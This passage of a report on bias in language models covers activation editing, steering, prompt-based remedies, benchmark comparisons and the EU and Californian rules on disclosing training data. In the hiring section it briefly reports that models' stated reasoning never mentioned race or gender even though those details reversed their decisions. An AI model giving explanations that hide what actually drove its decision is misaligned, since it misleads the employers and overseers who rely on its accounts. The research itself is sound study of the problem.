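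Biderman and colleagues hope that developers will be able to predict a bias early, correct it during training, and eventually design training that produces the intended behaviour. The strongest objection to this programme is that people already use these models and cannot wait for a theory. The researchers accept that quick fixes are often necessary and present their programme as an addition to them.

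The argument is convincing as a criticism of shallow repairs, but it doesn't show that earlier repairs would work better. Biderman and colleagues list designing a model's social bias as an open problem. Demir and colleagues' model lost much of its even-handedness during reward training, which also suggests that a good starting point is not enough. But their experiment is hard to interpret because the base model had gone through ordinary pretraining, so reward training may have revived old associations instead of adding new ones.

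Some evidence from alignment research suggests that changes to pretraining can be practical. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a pretraining mix improved models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what developers intend. The method complemented post-training and had only a marginal effect on general abilities. The study did not concern bias between social groups.

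### Projecting out a direction

Instead of retraining a model, researchers can edit its activations. The simplest edit is the one from amnesic probing, which removes whatever lies along a direction. For a direction u of length 1, it is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the gender direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). If "nurse" is at (2, 1), then h · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the edit gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). "Receptionist", at (3, 1.5), moves to (1.2, −0.9), and "captain", at (−2, −1), moves to (−0.8, 0.6). All three words now have a component of zero along u, but "nurse" and "receptionist" still point in the same direction, opposite to "captain".

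Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real word embeddings by studying two methods. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from finished embeddings. Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could delete. Both teams measured success by how little gender remained along the direction they had targeted.

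Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and sorted their debiased versions into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with nearly 100% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words and tested on 4,000 others predicted their original gender bias with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

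Later researchers developed more thorough methods of concept erasure. One such method, LEACE, makes the average activations of the two groups identical, which guarantees that a linear probe can learn nothing useful about the group. A nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart. For example, if one group's activations are split evenly between −1 and +1 and the other group's are all 0, both averages are 0, but a classifier that measures distance from 0 can separate the groups perfectly. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear, so linear erasure might not have stopped it from separating the groups.

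### Hiring with realistic details

An edit that removes only the linear part of the information could still make a decision fairer if the decision depends mostly on that part. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

Researchers gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a candidate's race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple setting, the warnings seemed to work, and the differences in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

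The researchers then kept the same warnings but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the smaller gender gaps favoured women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about as large. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

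The models' explanations never revealed the bias, so an employer could not have detected it by reading them alone. In one test, changing the demographic details reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

To correct the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented decisions. Instead of removing everything along a direction, they moved each activation to a neutral point b, halfway between the two groups' averages:

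h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

If the groups average 5 and 7 along the direction u, every activation ends up at the midpoint, 6. Projecting out u would instead put them all at 0, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. In early tests, this simpler edit left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers applied the midpoint edit to every token in every layer. The gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in tests with details from General Motors and the top-10% rule. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

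This is better evidence for editing activations than most steering experiments provide, because the directions came from one dataset and worked on another. It also demonstrates hidden bias more naturally than reversing mortgage decisions with a multiplier of 40, since a few lines about an employer were enough to expose the bias. But the prompts typically lacked a job description, and the study covered only two races and two genders. The researchers also aimed the edit at decisions and did not try to remove associations such as the one between nurses and women.

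### Steering with features and dialect directions

Other researchers add a direction to a model's activations instead of neutralising one. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. Steering by a factor between −5 and 5 left general abilities mostly intact, while stronger steering quickly damaged them.

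The results were hard to predict from the features' names. Raising a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9. A feature's name describes the text that activates it, which may have little to do with how the feature affects the output.

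Raising the features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives was more useful, and tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a multiple-choice test. Setting the multiple perspectives feature to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. Anthropic did not test longer answers. In a small comparison on political questions, ordinary prompts had effects about as strong and as well targeted as steering did.

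A steering direction tuned on one bias test may have little effect on another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used BBQ examples to compute steering directions for eight kinds of bias. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025) describes a way to find a gender direction without labelled examples, which would make such methods easier to apply.

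Steering has also made models better at continuing text in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a dialect direction computed from 7,000 pairs of texts. The researchers used causal tracing to choose four layers and added the direction there. Before steering, the six models continued African American English texts in the same dialect 30–44% of the time. Steering raised this to 50–66%, a gain of 18 to 24 points, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning. The models' choices for Standard American English texts changed by less than 3 points. One model, Phi-3, became noticeably worse at predicting Standard American English, as its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by 19%.

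Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They also found the steered versions exaggerated less often (5.1% against 35.2%). The speakers belonged to the research team, but the blind comparison limits how much they could favor the method.

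Steering may not reduce covert bias, because it moves activations towards those for African American English, a dialect that Hofmann and colleagues found models associate with negative traits. Encouragingly, the researchers who tested steering found that steered models more often gave the same sentiment label to both versions of a tweet, but they did not test judgements of intelligence, employability or guilt.

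### Hiding who is speaking

Organisations that cannot edit a model can still change its input. The simplest change is to remove names from applications, but other details may reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, but editing the race direction greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race.

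An employer could also remove colleges, clubs, addresses and anything else that hints at a candidate's group. Each deletion makes the résumé less useful for judging the candidate, and it is hard to know when to stop.

To reduce the effect of dialect bias, a program can translate text into Standard American English before another model reads it. Singh and colleagues roughly halved the accuracy gap by rewriting patients' accounts, which shows that this sort of step can help. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translation erases the dialect and leaves the bias against it in place. The paper also cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect.

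The objection is strongest when the translation replaces what a person wrote, as in a story or a message to a friend. It is weaker when a screening program uses the translation only to reach a decision and a person can still read the original. Even then, the translation has to be accurate. Changing "she be working" to "she is working" would lose the habitual meaning, that she works regularly, and change a fact about the applicant.

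### Eight methods on the same tests

Most of these studies used different models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods under the same conditions, four that change the prompt and four that change the model. The table shows their scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where higher is better. BBQ consists of short questions that the context does not answer, and FairMT-Bench consists of five-turn conversations.

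| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Warn the model about bias | 52.6% | 89.2% |
| Have it check and revise its answer | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| Have it rewrite the prompt first | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Have it reason step by step to avoid bias | 82.8% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tune on anti-stereotypical answers | 52.1% | 82.1% |
| Train it to prefer those answers to stereotypical ones | 58.6% | 82.5% |
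| Subtract the effect of training on biased answers | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Train it with separate scores for help and harm | 46.1% | 88.7% |

Prompts generally did better than training, and step-by-step reasoning did best in most cases. Rewriting the prompt worked well for short questions but poorly for conversations, where it sometimes changed what the user had asked. Subtracting the effect of biased training was the most effective training method on BBQ, but it seriously damaged the model. Llama's accuracy on a test of cause and effect fell from 94% to 60%.

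With the preference method, training only on examples about gender reduced other kinds of bias about as well as training on examples of all kinds. Ordinary fine-tuning generalised best when the examples covered every kind.

The comparison somewhat favors prompts, which could address the test directly. Three of the four training methods used short StereoSet items that look little like the test questions. Karvonen and Marks's results are another reason not to rely on prompts, because their warnings also worked until the setting became more realistic. Xu and colleagues did not test any edits to activations.

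The BBQ score is also easy to misread. It is the share of answers that are either anti-stereotypical or decline to choose:

score = (N_anti + N_unknown) / (N_stereo + N_anti + N_unknown)

One question describes a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asks who is productive. The model should say that it can't tell. A model that picked a person at random would score 50%, and six of the seven unmodified models scored between 44% and 54%. Their low scores may therefore reflect guessing more than a preference for stereotypes. Guessing could also explain the poor result for training with separate scores for help and harm, since models were less likely to say they couldn't tell after that training.

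### Overcorrection and trade-offs

A model that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100% on that test, although nothing in the question supports that choice. Developers who trained a model to reach that score could replace one prejudice with its opposite.

A remedy that pushes in the same direction everywhere is likely to overcorrect. Suppose a model selects women for interviews 4 percentage points less often than men for one job and 2 points more often for another. Training that raises women's rate by 4 points for both jobs closes the first gap but widens the second to 6 points. The average gap changes from 1 point against women to 3 points in their favour.

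A similar effect may explain why the hiring models favoured Black and female candidates, although Karvonen and Marks did not establish the cause. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared base and tuned models and found that the preferences for women and Black candidates were larger after post-training, which is consistent with this explanation. Moving activations to a midpoint avoids the problem in principle, because it removes a difference between groups whichever group it favours.

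Reducing one bias can also increase another. The dialect fine-tuning narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others, and the feature for gender bias also affected age bias. An average over groups or traits can improve while some of them get worse, so developers need to check each one separately. With many small groups, some apparent changes will be due to chance.

Equal treatment is also sometimes the wrong aim. A question about cancer screening may need a different answer for a woman than for a man, and an edit that neutralised gender at every token could make that answer worse. Karvonen and Marks tested general knowledge but not questions like this.

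Demir and colleagues dealt with this by sorting their prompt pairs into three types: pairs that should get the same answer, pairs that need different answers, and pairs where either is acceptable. When they applied their remedies only to the first type, answers to the second type did not get worse. They acknowledge that people will dispute the labels, and they plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rules to avoid presenting their own judgements as the truth.

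## Disclosing who is represented in training data

To correct an imbalance in a corpus, a developer needs to know whose text it contains. Outsiders need the same information to check the developer's work, because tests of a model's outputs or activations can't show which speakers are missing from the corpus. Researchers have proposed standard forms for recording these facts since 2018, and the European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data.

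### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. In a data statement, the creators of a dataset explain why they chose the texts, which varieties of language the texts contain, and in what situation people spoke or wrote them. They also describe the speakers and annotators, including details such as age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) recommends a short version of 60 to 100 words for papers that use the dataset. It adds that creators can write a statement years later, but will have lost information by then unless they kept strict records.

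"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al., 2021) sets out questions for the creators of any kind of dataset to answer about how they collected and cleaned the data and what others should use it for. One question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and how large each one is. Creators who never recorded these details can simply answer no.

Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model. Their main contribution on fairness is reporting test results separately for different groups, which can reveal a performance gap. They contain less about the people who wrote the training text, and many models have no card. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which only 44.2% of models on the sharing platform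 Hugging Face had one.

### A data statement for an imagined forum

Suppose a team collects three million public posts from a gardening forum and hires four people to label spam. Its data statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for choosing the text | Informal advice between amateurs, rare in the team's other sources |
| Language variety | English, mostly with British spelling; dialects unknown |
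| Number of speakers | 41,000 accounts; number of people unknown |
| Speakers' age, gender, ethnicity and class | Not recorded |
| Speakers' first language | Not recorded |
| Annotators | Three women and one man, aged 24 to 38, all native speakers of British English |
| Situation | Written from 2011 to 2025 for other members; mostly unedited, with replies after hours or days |
| Topics and format | Questions and answers about plants, pests and tools |

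The team can fill in almost everything except who the speakers were. Real data statements for internet text have the same gap. In *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of social media comments, the creators could identify speakers only by language. They assumed that many were Indian or Bangladeshi but acknowledged having no data to support this. The data statement in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) gives no speaker demographics because the original sources had none.

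A team can describe the writers of text it commissions much more easily than the writers of text it collects from the web. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) introduces a German hate speech dataset that contains both kinds of text. Annotators wrote some of the examples, so the dataset's creators could describe those writers in detail. Other sentences came from news websites, and the creators could only assume that most of the writers were German journalists, though some sentences looked more like readers' comments.

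The forum team could survey the members, but a survey with few replies leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a fraction r of members reply and a fraction p of those are women, the share of women among all members, P, must lie in the range

r p ≤ P ≤ r p + (1 − r)

If 10% of members reply and 60% of those who reply are women, the share of women among all members (P) could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. The team can narrow this range only by assuming something about the members who did not reply. Even an exact value of P would not give the share of the text that women wrote.

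### How rarely research datasets name a country

Most dataset creators don't document country either, although it is a simpler fact than age or class. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) searched 119,963 records in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They used language models to pick out papers that introduced or extended a dataset and to extract evidence of which countries' people it represented. This produced a core collection of 13,462 dataset records.

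Of these records, 18.2% had explicit evidence of which country was represented, such as a statement about where the participants lived. Including plausible inferences, for example from a regional variety of a language, raised the figure to 26.0%. The researchers could not establish any represented country for the other 9,956 records (74.0%).

The missing information makes estimates of representation very uncertain. The United States appears in 631 records, about 26% of those with explicit evidence. By the same reasoning as for the forum survey, its share of all the records could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. The true figure is probably not near either end, but records without a country are not a random sample. English is among the languages of 70.7% of the records with no established country, compared with 49.9% of those with explicit evidence.

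A dataset's language is a poor guide to which country it represents. China accounts for 89.2% of the country labels on Chinese-language datasets, but the United States, the United Kingdom and India together account for only about half of those on English-language datasets. The creators' location is also a poor guide. Egypt is represented in 58 records, and of the 55 that include where the creators worked, only 10.9% involved an Egyptian institution.

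Some of the 74% may reflect the method rather than poor documentation. Nwatu and colleagues designed the method to avoid false labels, and it avoided them in 97 of the 98 cases where human reviewers had found no supported country. That check doesn't measure how many documented countries the method missed. The records also count each dataset once, regardless of size. Still, nearly all of these datasets come with a paper by named researchers, so documentation is probably worse for the web text in a pretraining corpus.

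### What European and Californian law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission mentions copyright first among its reasons, but it also wants companies that build on a model to be able to assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination.

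California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system available to the state's residents. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must describe where the data came from, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

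The table shows which parts of the two laws' requirements mention languages, regions or speaker demographics. Developers may volunteer any of these details elsewhere.

| Part of the disclosure | Languages | Regions | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: languages of the whole corpus | Yes | No | No |
| EU: other features of the whole corpus | No | If readily available, relevant and practicable | If readily available, relevant and practicable |
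| EU: large public datasets | No | No | No |
| EU: smaller public datasets | Suggested | No | No |
| EU: commercially licensed data | No | No | No |
| EU: other private datasets | If the dataset is not publicly known | No | No |
| EU: pages the developer crawled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: data from users | No | No | No |
| EU: AI-generated data | No | No | No |
| EU: other data, including human feedback | No | No | No |
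| California: all listed items | No | No | No |

The row for crawled pages may require less than it appears to, because the template's wording is "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics" and a developer could argue that one of the three is enough. The row also excludes Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. For a large public dataset, a name and a link are usually enough.

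The summaries also lack the numbers needed to calculate any group's share of the text. Developers give the size of their text data in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", and need not reveal how they mixed their sources. They must describe how they removed illegal content, but the template does not cover data selection that aims to make a model more capable. A quality filter could therefore remove most of the text in a dialect without being mentioned in the summary. California's law covers data cleaning and its purpose, but not its effect on different groups.

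### Deadlines and court challenges

The EU obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law, did not change these dates, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. But it delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and lending, until 2 December 2027, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The delayed rules include Article 10, the part of the Act that deals most directly with representativeness. It requires training data to be "sufficiently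 representative" of the people a system will be used on.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* reports that requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of that month concerned security practices, not training data.

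California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in court. On 5 March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* points out that this ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force.

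### What two leading developers disclose

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the corpus as "multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages" and others. In the field for regional and demographic features, OpenAI wrote that the corpus aims for "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". It used the same two descriptions in *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, so readers can't tell whether the mix of languages changed between the three models.

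OpenAI also reports generating synthetic text to supplement areas where specialised data is scarce, including some languages. This can increase a language's share of the tokens without adding text from more of its speakers, and the summary doesn't include how much of each language's text people wrote.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is slightly more specific. It names English, Chinese, French and Spanish as languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as languages with lower volumes. Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton far fewer than a million, so the amount of text could vary widely within the second group. Anthropic left out the template's field for regional and demographic features. Neither company gives a percentage for any language, and neither reports the age, gender or nationality of anyone whose text it used.

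System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have been similarly general about sources. The 2025 card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated. It also includes results on the bias test BBQ, but these don't show who supplied the training text.

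The Stanford document is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers changed the criteria and added companies between editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### What outsiders can check in open corpora

Open corpora let outsiders check a developer's description against the text. The audits of C4's block list, the counts of state media articles and the comparison of Dolma with OLMo's output all depended on this access. The Allen Institute's search tool OLMoTrace lets users find passages in the training text that match an OLMo model's answer word for word. These methods can show which websites and languages a corpus contains and what a filter removed, but they seldom show who wrote the text.

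Developers of closed models could make some of these checks possible without releasing their corpora. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl but not which of its snapshots they used. With that detail, researchers could examine the same raw pages, though not the developer's filtered version.

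The group also found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. The template requires the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or a shorter list for small companies. OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe types of site, such as technical repositories and document-sharing services. The Commission's notice is partly responsible, because it describes the list as a "summarised narrative". A list of domains would be one of the best available clues to who wrote the text, since a Nigerian forum and an American university's site have very different contributors.

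### Missing records and privacy

Developers can reasonably object that they don't know who wrote most of their web text. Guessing would be unreliable and would mean inferring sensitive facts about millions of people without their consent. An entry of "not recorded" is more useful than a guess, because readers then know not to assume that the corpus represents any particular population.

The objection is much weaker for post-training, where developers or their contractors hire people and can ask them about their demographics. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a DeepMind paper about an early chatbot, includes tables of its raters' demographics. All lived in the United Kingdom, 54% were female and 81% were white. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) gives similar details for a research dataset, whose annotators were 73.6% white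 and mostly born in the United States or the United Kingdom. The EU template has no question about annotators' demographics, although developers could answer one far more easily than a question about web authors.

Asking people about their backgrounds requires planning. *Did they answer?* (2021) used crowdworkers in the United States and recorded nothing about their age, gender, ethnicity or first language.

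Publishing such details about a small group can expose its members. The project on indirect answers had 12 annotators, including one native speaker each of Korean and Nepali, and the data statement reports that all 12 were middle class. Anyone who knows that a colleague took part learns that colleague's class. Merging small categories would not help, because the whole group gave the same answer. Totals by broad age group and region would carry much less risk for the thousands of raters a large developer might employ.

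### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers treat the composition of their training data as valuable. xAI argued in a court filing that California's training-transparency law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). The judge was not persuaded at that stage and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

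The argument for secrecy is strongest for exact data mixtures and little-known sources, because disclosing them could help a competitor copy a successful recipe. Disclosing the age range of a company's annotators probably would not. The share of text in each language falls somewhere in between, and developers could report it in ranges. They could also give more precise figures to a regulator in confidence, but then the public would depend on the regulator to notice a problem.

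Copyright gives developers another reason to be vague, since a list of sources could help someone sue them. The AI Accountability Lab noted that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of users' comments, and it found no summaries that mentioned data sources involved in current lawsuits. Helping rightsholders is one of the EU law's stated purposes, so this legal exposure is partly intentional. But a statement that 2% of a corpus is Nigerian English identifies no copyrighted work, so developers could publish demographic totals even while disputes about individual sources continue.

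### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

The best evidence that disclosure rules matter is the rise in the number of published training data summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August, days after enforcement began. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. Some of the increase reflects new models and a longer search, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines encouraged companies to publish.

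Most of the new summaries contain little detail. The lab grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The six that received an A or A+ for transparency came from four smaller developers, including the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab accuses most companies of trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave general descriptions in their first filings under California's law.

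The grades measure how well a company completed the template, not how much it revealed about people, so they give companies little incentive to volunteer more. Bria AI, which makes an image generator, received an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, volunteered that its corpus included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Its summary received a C+ for usefulness, mainly for other reasons.

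Feedback from outsiders has had mixed results so far. The Swiss team met the researchers, accepted their criticisms of its summary for the Apertus models and promised to address them in the next one. The summary for Apertus 1.5 then received a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

None of this shows that any developer has changed whose text it collects, keeps or pays for. To find out, researchers would need the same figures for successive models, such as each language's share of the tokens, the share of that language's text that each filter removed, and the countries where annotators lived. Developers could calculate the first two without knowing anything about individual authors, but neither law requires them to publish any of the three.
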